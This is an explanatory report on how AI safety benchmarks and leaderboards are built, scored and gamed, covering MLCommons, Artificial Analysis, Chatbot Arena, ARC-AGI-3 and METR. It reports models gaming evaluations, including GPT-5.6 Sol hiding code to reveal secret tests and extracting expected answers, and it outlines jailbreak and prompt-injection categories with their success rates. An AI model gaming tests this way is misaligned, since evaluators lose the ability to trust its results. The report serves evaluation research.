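Many of BetterBench's criteria take little work to meet, so a low score could lead to quick improvements. To find out whether low scores have this effect, the team could score the original 24 benchmarks again and compare them with similar ones it had never rated. Without the unrated group, it would be hard to separate the effect of the ratings from general improvement in the field. The 2026 reviews can't replace this comparison because they cover different benchmarks and use different criteria.

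Interviews with safety benchmark developers suggest that a rating may not be enough to get them to keep their benchmarks up to date. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers from universities and companies between November 2025 and January 2026 for *Between Rigor and Reality*. Only one regularly updated his benchmark. The others had not updated theirs since publication and had no plans to, mainly because updating took time and money and brought them little reward.

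Benchmark developers often had no idea whether anyone used their work. One had meant to maintain a benchmark but lost the incentive after hearing almost nothing about who, if anyone, had adopted it. A public rating would at least show developers that someone had examined their benchmark, although it wouldn't fund any fixes.

The one who did update his benchmark gave each set of questions an expiry date. He assumed that AI companies would collect any prompt he published and that their models would soon stop failing on it. Some evaluators keep their prompts secret for this reason, but secrecy makes the test harder for others to rate.

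The developers also disagreed about what low agreement between human raters means. One had held repeated training sessions to get mental health experts to agree on which replies were harmful. Another thought that disagreement about safety was often genuine, for example because stereotypes differ between countries, and that a benchmark should represent the range of views. If she is right, a high agreement rate isn't always a sign of quality, since a developer can raise it by recruiting raters with similar backgrounds. Users would then need to know who the raters were as well as how often they agreed.

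The developers who worked in industry said their companies based important safety decisions on internal tests, red-teaming, user logs and feedback rather than published benchmarks. BetterBench covers only public benchmarks, so its ratings could improve every one of them without changing these internal tests. Five people, most of them from the researchers' own networks, can't represent the whole field, but they had no obvious reason to play down the importance of their own work.

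Official guidance may reach more people. NIST released a draft, AI 800-2, at the end of January 2026 and accepted comments until 31 March. According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* (Smith, 2026), the draft advises evaluators to state what they want to measure, how they will use the result, and whether a benchmark measures it directly or only serves as a proxy. The draft also recommends reporting the uncertainty of scores, which more than half of the 24 benchmarks BetterBench assessed did not do, and warns that a model with internet access may look up the answers.

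This advice is mainly for people who choose and run benchmarks, but it could indirectly influence benchmark developers if evaluators avoided tests that make the advice hard to follow. Li and colleagues see NIST as a possible channel for telling developers who uses their benchmarks. The draft also cautions that automated benchmarks work best when tasks are stable and answers verifiable, and less well when judgments are subjective or people are involved. Much safety testing involves subjective judgments or people, so an evaluator who followed the guidance closely might sometimes decide not to use a benchmark.

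Reuel and colleagues suggest a stronger incentive, in which regulators would accept a benchmark as proof of compliance only if its quality rating reached a minimum score. Developers would then have a reason to maintain their benchmarks, but also a much stronger reason to focus on the points that are easiest to earn.

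## AILuminate and the Artificial Analysis Safety Index: grading models by test

A rating of benchmarks does little to help a buyer choose a chatbot unless somebody also runs the good benchmarks and publishes each model's results. MLCommons, the industry group behind an early safety benchmark that BetterBench scored, does this with AILuminate, which grades models from Poor to Excellent. In October 2026, MLCommons released version 1.0 of a second benchmark, introduced a year earlier, which tests how well models' safeguards hold when users try to get around them. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched a competing safety score on 1 December 2026.

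### From an answer to a grade

AILuminate covers twelve hazards. Five are physical: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons. Another five are non-physical: defamation, hate, privacy, intellectual property and non-violent crimes. The last two, sexual content and specialised advice, depend on context. A chatbot may answer a medical question, for example, as long as it adds that it isn't a professional.

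AILuminate's prompts imitate a malicious or vulnerable user with at most moderate knowledge, according to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*. Each test is one prompt and one answer, so the grade doesn't cover long conversations.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports that AILuminate has more than 24,000 prompts in each language. About 12,000 are public, for developers to practise on, and MLCommons keeps the rest hidden for official grading so that developers can't train on them. MLCommons can also compare a model's scores on the two sets to detect cheating, because a model that does much better on the public prompts has probably trained on them. But outsiders can't check the hidden prompts for faults. Testing a model on its developer's servers also reveals the hidden prompts to the developer, unless it has agreed not to keep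 them.

A group of specially tuned language models judges the answers. Under the current version of the standard, the judges give each answer two scores from 0 to 2. The legitimisation score measures whether the answer treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable, and the enablement score measures whether it gives the user practical help. For most hazards, a 2 on either makes the answer a violation. An answer that condemns fraud and then gives usable instructions is a violation because it scores 0 on legitimisation but 2 on enablement.

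MLCommons then compares the model's share of violating answers with that of a reference. In the first version, the reference combined the two safest models that had fewer than 15 billion parameters and were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. The last column below shows what each grade would mean if the reference gave violating answers to 2% of prompts.

| Grade | Violations compared with the reference | Violation rate if the reference's is 2% |
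|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Fixed limit of 0.1% of answers | Under 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than half as many | 0.1% to 1% |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many | 1% to 3% |
| Fair | Between 1.5 and 3 times as many | 3% to 6% |
| Poor | More than 3 times as many | Over 6% |

Suppose a model gives violating answers to 300 of 12,000 hidden prompts, or 2.5%. That is 1.25 times the reference rate of 2%, so the model is graded Good. If MLCommons later switches to safer reference models with a rate of 1.2%, the same model's rate is 2.08 times the reference, and its grade drops to Fair even though the model hasn't changed. A relative grade helps a buyer compare the models now on sale, but readers need the percentages to see whether models in general are getting safer.

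The model in this example earns a "Good" even though it gives a bad answer to one harmful request in 40. MLCommons describes the grade as a sign that a model is about as safe as the reference or safer, within the hazards tested, but says that even a good result doesn't show that a model is safe. It also warns of substantial uncertainty from the choice of prompts, judging errors and variation between answers.

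In the first round of grades, which covered models that are now old, none of the 15 systems got Excellent, four got Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor. Google's small Gemma 2 9b got Very Good, one grade above OpenAI's much better-known GPT-4o.

### Requests in disguise

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get past a model's safeguards. For example, a user might wrap a request that the model would normally refuse in a piece of fiction. The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0 sends each model a set of harmful requests twice, once in plain form and once in disguise, and compares the results:

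resilience gap = violation rate in disguise − violation rate in plain form

Maple and colleagues used 264 requests from AILuminate's public set, 24 for each of 11 hazards. They left out specialised advice, because someone who attacks a model's safeguards would ignore a disclaimer. They disguised the requests with twelve known attacks from research papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions, and later dropped one attack that the judges couldn't handle.

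To avoid picking models by hand, the team ranked open-weight models by their downloads from Hugging Face in the previous month and took at most one per developer in each of two size classes. This gave ten models, but the team lost two when the hosting service changed what it offered. The team excluded closed models, partly because their terms of service may forbid such attacks and partly to keep other companies from seeing the prompts. So the benchmark doesn't cover the products most people use, such as ChatGPT.

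Across the eight models, the average violation rate rose from 11.08% on plain requests to 18.65% on disguised ones, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The gap averaged about 21 points for the three smaller models and roughly zero for the five larger ones. Google's Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 gave fewer violating answers to the disguised requests than to the plain ones. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B had a gap of 3.3 points.

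A negative gap may mean that a model has learned to recognise disguises. It may also mean that the model didn't understand the disguised request, or that the judges didn't understand its answer. Maple and colleagues can't yet tell these explanations apart. Putting harmless requests in the same disguises could separate the first two. A model that refuses those too is reacting to the disguise, and one that answers them has understood the requests.

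With so few models, the difference between small and large ones could easily come from the choice of models. Gemma 4 31B counts as large, although it sits at the boundary between the classes, which is 31 billion parameters. If it had counted as small, the mean gap for small models would have fallen from about 21 points to less than 16.

The attacks mattered most for the hazards that models normally handle best.

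| Hazard | Gap in points | Violations, plain requests | Violations, disguised requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 15.11 | 1.56% | 16.67% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 14.20 | 3.65% | 17.85% |
| Child sexual exploitation | 9.57 | 5.21% | 14.78% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 1.99 | 14.06% | 16.05% |
| Sexual content | −2.64 | 20.31% | 17.67% |

For each hazard, the figures for plain requests come from 24 requests to each of eight models, or 192 answers, so the 1.56% for violent crimes is just three answers. The figures don't show how often models fail in ordinary use, because the team chose requests that at least two of 12 systems had answered unsafely in a trial. It also chose requests that most of the systems had handled well, so that the attacks could cause new failures.

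Attacks that used role-play or a ready-made template succeeded most often, producing violations in 35.7% of answers, followed by those that asked for the answer in a particular structure (32.8%). Attacks that mainly changed the surface of the text, for example by encoding it, produced violations in less than 15% of answers.

One graded model, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, had an unfair disadvantage. The team had a rule against grading any model that helped to create the attacks, but found after testing that Qwen had helped to write the prompts for one of them. It kept Qwen in and calculated that leaving out that attack wouldn't change Qwen's grade. But the team had also tuned all the attacks for the highest success rate on three models, including Qwen, and the calculation doesn't account for that.

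### How often the judges are wrong

To check the automated judges, Maple and colleagues collected 859 human-labelled answers. Nine reviewers independently labelled the first 40. Their agreement was high on whether an answer was a violation (0.88), but lower on legitimisation (0.54) and enablement (0.63). Two reviewers can agree that an answer is a violation but disagree about why. A single reviewer then labelled the other 819, so most of the labels depend on one person's judgment.

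By these labels, the judges passed 16.4% of the violating answers and flagged 37.9% of the acceptable ones. Maple and colleagues preferred false alarms to missed violations and found no better balance, but they say both rates are above their target.

These error rates can't hold for the benchmark as a whole. Judges who flag 37.9% of acceptable answers would report a violation rate of at least 37.9% even for perfectly behaved models, but the benchmark's overall rates were 11.08% and 18.65%. The labelled answers must have been harder to judge, perhaps because they included fewer plain refusals. This suggests that the judges are more accurate on the full benchmark, but it also means that nobody can use the published error rates to correct its results.

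Maple and colleagues argue that the judges were stable enough for relative grades, because comparing each model with a reference cancels part of the error that affects both. But shared error can also push the grades closer together. Suppose the reference's true violation rate is 2% and a model's is 6%, three times as high, which is a Poor. If the judges catch every violation but also flag 5% of acceptable answers, the measured rates are 6.9% and 10.7%. The model's measured rate is then only 1.55 times the reference's, and it gets a Fair.

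Comparing a model with a reference also adds the reference's random error to the grade. In the jailbreak benchmark, the reference is a single model that answered 264 plain requests. If 13 of its answers were violations (about 5%), its true rate could plausibly be between 3% and 8%. A model with a 10% violation rate would be graded Poor if the reference's true rate were 3% and Good if it were 8%.

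### Secret attacks and blind data

Scientists usually publish enough for others to repeat their work, but criminals could use the prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, and developers could train on them to raise their grades. Criminal use is a bigger problem with open-weight models, since nobody can repair the copies that people have already downloaded. Maple and colleagues describe a conflict between transparency and these risks, which they settled as follows.

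| Subject | Published | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Each named model | Overall grade and resilience gap | Results by hazard and by type of attack |
| All models together | Results by hazard and by type of attack | Individual prompts and answers |
| Attacks | General types | Which attacks they used, the disguised prompts and the code |
| Judges | Scoring rules, stages and error rates | Which models judge, their instructions and their thresholds |

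MLCommons offers authorised auditors and researchers controlled access to the withheld material. Maple and colleagues give the example of a review of the attacks by an MLCommons member, which is a weaker check than a review by someone with no stake in the benchmark.

MLCommons doesn't publish each model's results by hazard, partly because it can't yet calculate proper margins of error for them. Child-safety experts told MLCommons that organisations responding to child sexual exploitation would find such results valuable, and it expects to publish them in future. But it has accepted a member's condition that results this sensitive need margins of error, and each hazard has only 24 requests and the judges' verdicts don't include confidence levels. For indiscriminate weapons, the main reason is the danger of publishing the results, and MLCommons doesn't expect ever to publish more than the combined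 figures.

Until then, a charity choosing a model for a helpline can't use this benchmark to find out which one best handles disguised requests about suicide.

MLCommons has a strong reason to hide the attacks, but less reason to hide the judges' mistakes. It could publish a sample of harmless answers that the judges wrongly flagged, which would help outsiders find the cause without teaching anyone an attack. Some developers might learn how to avoid being flagged, but judges that flag so many acceptable answers need replacing anyway, and MLCommons plans a new design for version 1.1.

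NIST also relies on hidden data. Its AI Technology Evaluation, which it announced in July 2026, invites researchers to contribute unpublished datasets with a task for each. In return, NIST tests leading models on the data and tells the researchers how the models compare, as PYMNTS reported. Developers can submit their models and see how they rank against competitors. NIST planned four phases, starting with a small number of outside models and tasks.

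Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* describes the programme as focused on safety, with the first tests due in August 2026. But the first three subjects, quantum science, genomics and public safety, involve image or video analysis, and the tests measure how well a model does that analysis. A good genomics score is therefore evidence that a model is useful to a laboratory, not that it is safe. NIST warns against drawing broad conclusions from a few datasets and says that publishing a result isn't government approval.

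Participation is voluntary, so a developer that expects to do badly can decline. NIST's tests of leading models for the researchers could partly make up for this if NIST chooses the models.

### One score for refusing and helping

AILuminate counts only violations, so a model can get a top grade by refusing everything. The Artificial Analysis Safety Index is meant to prevent this. According to Artificial Analysis's *Toward a safer future* (2026), it combines versions of four public tests (FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench) with the company's own test of whether refusals hold up against common attacks. The launch chart drew on a list of 56 models.

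The score combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless requests that it answers. Artificial Analysis calls this a refusal-weighted mean, in which refusals count for more because the harms are so serious. If it's an ordinary weighted average, the formula is

score = w × refusal rate + (1 − w) × answer rate

where w is the weight on refusals. The choice of w can decide which model wins, as two invented models and three invented weights show.

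| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 98% | 88% |
| Harmless requests answered | 70% | 95% |
| Score with equal weights | 84.0 | 91.5 |
| Score if refusals count double | 88.7 | 90.3 |
| Score if refusals count triple | 91.0 | 89.8 |

Model B scores higher than Model A if refusals count double but lower if they count triple, although both scoring methods are refusal-weighted. Model A overtakes Model B when refusals make up more than five-sevenths of the score, or about 71%.

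Model B answers six times as many harmful requests as Model A, which matters a great deal if the requests are about nerve agents. Model A refuses six times as many harmless requests, which a company that wants a customer-service assistant would notice every day. Even a triple weight doesn't fully solve the problem of a model that refuses everything, which would score 75, slightly more than a model that refuses 70% of harmful requests and answers 88% of harmless ones.

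Scale AI's *Fortress* pairs each harmful prompt with a harmless one and publishes separate scores for risk and for needless refusals. It ranks models by risk and shows the refusal score in brackets. Buyers have to weigh the two scores themselves, but they can choose weights that suit their work.

The first version of the Artificial Analysis Safety Index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It deliberately omits bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the right answer is a matter of judgment, and data privacy, where it depends heavily on context. Artificial Analysis plans to add these later. The narrow scope makes the score easier to defend, but a model could still flatter its users or give them biased advice without lowering its score.

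The index also barely addresses one danger that Artificial Analysis mentions when introducing it. The company cites recent incidents in which models did damage while persistently pursuing a goal. A model that refuses every harmful request can still cause such an incident while carrying out a harmless request.

Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' services, but runs open-weight models on its own machines without separate safety filters. It aims to imitate what a determined attacker could do, and an attacker who downloads a model can leave the filters off. The comparison is fair for that purpose, but the score will be too pessimistic for a bank that runs an open-weight model behind a good filter. In AILuminate's first round, two Mistral models were graded Fair on their own and Good when a filter checked their answers. MLCommons published both results, which is useful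 both to the bank and to someone worried about attackers.

### Developers who help to write the test

People who work for AI developers help produce both ratings. The jailbreak paper has authors from Google DeepMind, NVIDIA and Microsoft, and Google made two of the eight models it grades. Artificial Analysis wrote its list of risks in partnership with NVIDIA and Microsoft, which also build models. The list's supporters include other developers, such as AI21 and NAVER, as well as Scale AI, which made one of the index's five tests.

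Developers can help design tests because they see attacks and failures that never become public, and companies that use AI can help because they know which ones cause them trouble. A developer will also find it harder to dismiss a low grade from a test its own staff helped design.

But a developer can benefit without changing any scores. It can argue for leaving out a hazard on which its models do badly, or for a weight that suits them, and there may be a respectable case for both. Artificial Analysis says that its industry partners identified the harms of most concern, so they did influence what the index covers. The result is hard to object to here, since few people would leave out weapons or child safety. The partners' influence will matter more when the company adds bias and manipulation, because people disagree about what a good answer is in those areas.

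Some of MLCommons's rules make it harder to favour a member's model. It selects models to test by their downloads, and it doesn't grade models that serve as judges. Developers get 14 days' notice, and in this round they could block publication only if a model's licence forbade benchmarking, which none did. But these rules don't cover the hidden prompts and attacks. Readers also need to know whether a developer's employees can see those, and what stops them from telling the colleagues who train its models.

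### Agents, and rankings that disagree

The security company Gray Swan tests models as agents in its Frontier Hazard Tracker. It worked with NVIDIA on 12 new tests, which brought the total to 17. The tests cover the same five broad areas as the Artificial Analysis list of risks. Gray Swan also supports that list, so the overlap isn't independent evidence that these areas matter.

Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports results for two kinds of failure. Reward hacking means getting a high score on a task without really doing it, for example by tampering with the check. Prompt injection means planting instructions in material that the agent reads, so that it follows the attacker instead of the user.

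| Failure | Lowest rates | Highest rates |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8%; Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 4.1% | Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%; Grok 4.7 50.9% |
| Prompt injection | Gemini 4 Argon 2.3%; Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5% | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3%; Kimi K3.1 Pro 64.7% |

The reward-hacking test has only 25 scenarios. If each model had tried each scenario once, the lowest possible rate above zero would be 4%, so a rate of 0.8% suggests repeated attempts. Repeating a scenario shows how consistently a model behaves in it, but not how the model would behave in others. A three-point difference between the best models may therefore mean little, though a 50-point difference almost certainly reflects a real difference in how models behave.

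NVIDIA's own Nemotron did worst on prompt injection, so the partnership evidently didn't protect it. Gray Swan has a different interest. It sells AI security, so it benefits when models look insecure.

Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports in his headline that open models fared worst. That fits the prompt-injection results for Nemotron and Kimi, which are both open-weight, but the two highest reported reward-hacking rates belong to closed models from Google and xAI.

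These rankings are hard to compare with others because developers replace their models quickly. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI estimated what it would cost an attacker to reliably get past the safeguards of four models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 withstood the attacks, but breaking those of Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5 cost less than $300. None of these versions appears in the tracker results above or in the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark.

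The tests allow only a rough comparison of developers. Anthropic and OpenAI do better than xAI and Google in FAR.AI's test and on reward hacking, but Google has the two best reported results on prompt injection. Results for Moonshot's Kimi also vary. Version K2.6 did better on disguised requests than on plain ones in the MLCommons benchmark, while 64.7% of Gray Swan's prompt injections succeeded against K3.1 Pro. The newer version may be less secure. More probably, refusing a user's disguised request and ignoring an instruction hidden in a document are different skills, so a buyer should look for the test that matches the job. Finding out which explanation is right would require running both tests on the same version of Kimi.

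## Chatbot Arena: private testing and selective publication of scores

The best-documented case of selective reporting in an AI ranking concerns Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena), a website that ranks AI models by visitors' votes. The votes measure which answers people prefer, not whether the answers are safe. But the ranking matters a great deal to developers, and Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, writes that investors use its scores to judge billions of dollars of investment.

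### From votes to a ranking

A visitor types a prompt and gets answers from two unnamed models. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one model, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the names only after the vote, so a model's reputation can't sway the visitor's choice, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains. There is no button for rating safety, and a dangerous answer can win if the visitor finds it useful.

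Simply counting wins would be unfair to models that had faced strong opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength R and assumes that

P(A beats B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

Software then finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. These also predict results for pairs of models that voters haven't compared. If A beats B in 60% of votes, its odds are 1.5 to 1. If B beats C equally often, the formula gives A odds of 2.25 to 1 of beating C, or a 69% chance. Arena converts the strengths into points on the scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

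The formula is less accurate when the two models are closely related. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) found in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the formula predicts, probably because voters notice only the few details that differ. Correcting for this barely changed the leaderboard order.

Random error in the scores is a bigger problem because the top models' scores are so close. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the first-ranked model beat the 20th-ranked in only 58% of votes, which is a lead of about 56 points, or three points per place.

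### 27 versions before one release

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 developers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

Arena's public data leaves out private tests, so the team also collected about 5,800 votes from the website between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models which company had developed them. If a model consistently named the same company, the team attributed it to that company. Some of these attributions may be wrong, since models can give false or inconsistent answers about their origin.

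By this count, Meta tested 27 private variants shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10. The team found no private variants from academic labs. Developers saw the private scores and could choose which variant to release, and the scores of the other variants stayed private.

Meta's published entry caused a separate dispute. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then added the version that people could download.

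To find out how much private testing helps, Singh's team submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling Arena they were identical. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

### Unequal access to votes and prompts

Developers also learn what Arena's visitors ask, because a company that runs its own model for Arena receives every prompt sent to that model. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%.

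One reason is that Arena showed some models far more often than others. Individual models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's votes, but the figure for the startup Reka never exceeded 3.3%. Arena had also almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired.

Old prompts are useful because visitors repeat them. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word the following month.

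The team then tested whether training on Arena data would help. They trained three copies of a small Cohere model, identical except for the share of training data that came from Arena. A language model compared the copies' answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena's visitors. The team also tested the copies on MMLU to see whether any improvement carried over to general knowledge.

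| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112%, while the MMLU score fell slightly. Training on Arena data evidently made the model better at answering the kinds of questions Arena's visitors ask, without making it more knowledgeable. The experiment doesn't show that any company trained its models this way to improve their ranking.

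### Arena's reply and the revised paper

Arena disputed most of the findings, and Singh and colleagues revised some of them.

Arena first objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models, which left out open-weight models such as Llama, and gave its own figure of 40.9%. The revised paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for open-weight ones, a total of 38.6%. The two sides now nearly agree on the numbers but still disagree about whether the distribution is fair. Arena says it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience.

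Arena also denied favouring large companies. It said that any developer could test as many variants as Arena had room for, and that big companies submitted more because they built more. By its count, it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025, including vision models, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. According to the revised paper, the four private Cohere variants on the main leaderboard were part of the experiment. Cohere had tested none there before.

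Arena responded to the charge that its policy was unstated by pointing out that it had published rules for unreleased models in March 2024. But it also promised that a future version of the rules would "explicitly state" that every developer may test several variants. A small lab reading the old rules could easily have missed that it was allowed to do this.

Arena objected that the margins of error in the experiment with identical copies overlapped, so the 17-point difference was ordinary noise. This is correct, and the revised paper includes the margins. But a developer that can choose among several noisy scores benefits from this kind of noise.

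Arena's stronger objection was that the training experiment used ArenaHard, a fixed set of prompts with an automated judge, instead of real votes. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and Arena's rankings. That correlation may not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena's prompts, so the 112% gain on ArenaHard can't be read as a gain on Arena itself.

The largest disagreement was over how much private testing can raise a score. Arena said the paper's figure of more than 100 points came from a simulation with an arbitrarily chosen spread of scores. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, which would fall to zero as new votes came in. The revised paper gives a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another, although testing more variants should increase the gain.

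### How much the best of N scores gains

A short calculation shows which side is closer. Assume that a developer tests N equally good variants, and that each score is the true strength plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard error σ. The best score stays below a given level only if all N scores do. If that level is z standard errors above the true strength, the probability is Φ(z)^N, where Φ(z) is the chance that a single score stays below it. The best score therefore exceeds the true strength on average by

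expected excess = σ × ∫ z × N × φ(z) × Φ(z)^(N−1) dz

where φ is the normal bell curve and the integral runs over all values of z. This comes to 0.56σ for two variants, 1.54σ for 10 and 2.0σ for 27.

A vote between two evenly matched models is like a coin toss, so after n votes the standard error of the log-odds is 2/√n. One unit of log-odds is worth about 174 Arena points, so the standard error of a score is about 347/√n points if we ignore ties and errors in the opponents' scores. After 1,000 votes, the minimum Arena requires, it is about 11 points. The margins of roughly ±21 points on the two identical copies imply the same figure, if they are the usual 95% intervals.

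| Equal variants tested | Expected excess in standard errors | Points after 1,000 votes each | Points after 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

For 50 variants and 3,000 votes, the calculation gives 14 points, close to Arena's estimate of 11 and far below 100. But the 22 points expected for the best of 27 variants after 1,000 votes would still raise a model about seven places near the top of the March 2026 ranking. New votes then reduce the advantage. If that variant gets another 2,000 votes after its release, and Arena pools them with the first 1,000, the expected excess falls to about 7 points, though the company may already have advertised the higher rank by then.

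The calculation doesn't hold if some variants really are better than others. Suppose their true strengths also vary with a standard deviation of 11 points. The best of 27 scores will then be about 31 points above the average variant, but half of that lead is luck and the other half is a real difference in how much voters like the model, which won't disappear with new votes. Arena uses this argument to defend private testing, which helps developers find their best model. The model voters like best may still be worse in ways they can't easily check, such as the accuracy of its medical answers.

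The errors in the variants' scores may also be related. When all the variants answer the same fixed set of questions, a set that happens to be easy or hard affects all their scores, and similar variants tend to make the same mistakes. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) calculates that choosing among 27 related variants requires the same statistical correction as choosing among 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar the related variants are. On Arena each variant gets its own votes, so the errors should be closer to independent.

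Yang and Chen also examined 394 pairs of adjacent models on another ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 pairs, the score gap was too small to show that the higher-ranked model was better, even without any hidden selection.

Banning private tests wouldn't remove the advantage entirely, because a developer could publicly release several near-identical models and hope that one scored well by chance. Hays and colleagues propose that developers rank their own models before the votes are counted. If the votes contradict a developer's ranking, every model involved gets the lowest of their scores. An extra copy then brings almost no benefit, and they prove that this holds approximately even if developers try to exploit the rule.

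### What the rules allow in 2026

Arena's rules, last updated on 30 April 2026, include some of the five main recommendations in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, but not the most important one.

| Recommendation from Singh and colleagues | Arena's rules in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant tested | Developers get private scores and can withdraw unreleased models |
| Set a public limit on private variants | Several variants allowed, with no stated number |
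| Retire equal shares of open and closed models | No such quota |
| Choose pairs of models to reduce uncertainty fastest | Usually an equal chance for each public model, with more votes for new or leading ones |
| List every retired model | A public list of models retired from voting |

If a developer tests a model anonymously and then releases it, Arena marks the score as preliminary until the model receives enough new votes. This rule is broader than the one Arena promised in its 2025 reply, which covered only releases with more than 10 variants tested at once. But the current rules don't specify how many new votes are enough, whereas the reply set the number at 2,000.

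Arena also can't stop testing a public model once it has started, so a developer can't withdraw the model after poor early results. Developers still get conversation data to help them improve their unreleased models.

Publishing the number of private variants beside each score would let readers estimate how much selective publication may have inflated it. Arena may be reluctant to impose this on its customers. According to Sacra's investor research, *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns*, some of the companies Arena ranks also pay it for private evaluations.

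### One model, two test set-ups

A developer can have a choice of scores without testing 27 variants, because changing the harness can affect a score more than luck does. This happened in September 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own methods for managing long tasks, which for Astra means keeping the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarising the history when it gets too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at several levels of reasoning effort, including these three.

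| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Both results are valid. The Standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the other shows what a customer might get by using OpenAI's features. OpenAI had argued for the second approach in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games when it could keep its reasoning and summarise its history. OpenAI gains from the higher score, but its objection to a harness that discards the model's plans after every move is reasonable.

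Comparing results from different harnesses is a mistake. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, still a very large improvement over Sol.

The error would matter more in a test of dangerous abilities. An evaluator who used only a basic harness could conclude that a model can't do something it can do with tools any customer can switch on.

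### When the model cheats

A model can also raise its own score. METR (2026) encountered this in June when it tried to measure the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. METR estimates it from software tasks of different lengths.

METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test or uses a forbidden method instead of solving the task. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent harness. In one task, it hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the secret tests that would check its work. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

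METR usually counts such attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

Each rule has a flaw. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving it out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval became so wide.

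METR considers none of the three figures robust. It based its conclusion that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models on the long-term trend and on other benchmark results that OpenAI supplied. A headline with only one of the three figures would have hidden how inconclusive the test was. METR also notes that the wording of its prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate isn't a fixed property of the model.

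OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication and could have blocked conclusions based on confidential information. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions. METR found the obvious cheating somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous behaviour. If a later model cheated less, METR would have to ask whether that model was more honest or better at hiding its cheating.

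### When the model recognises a test

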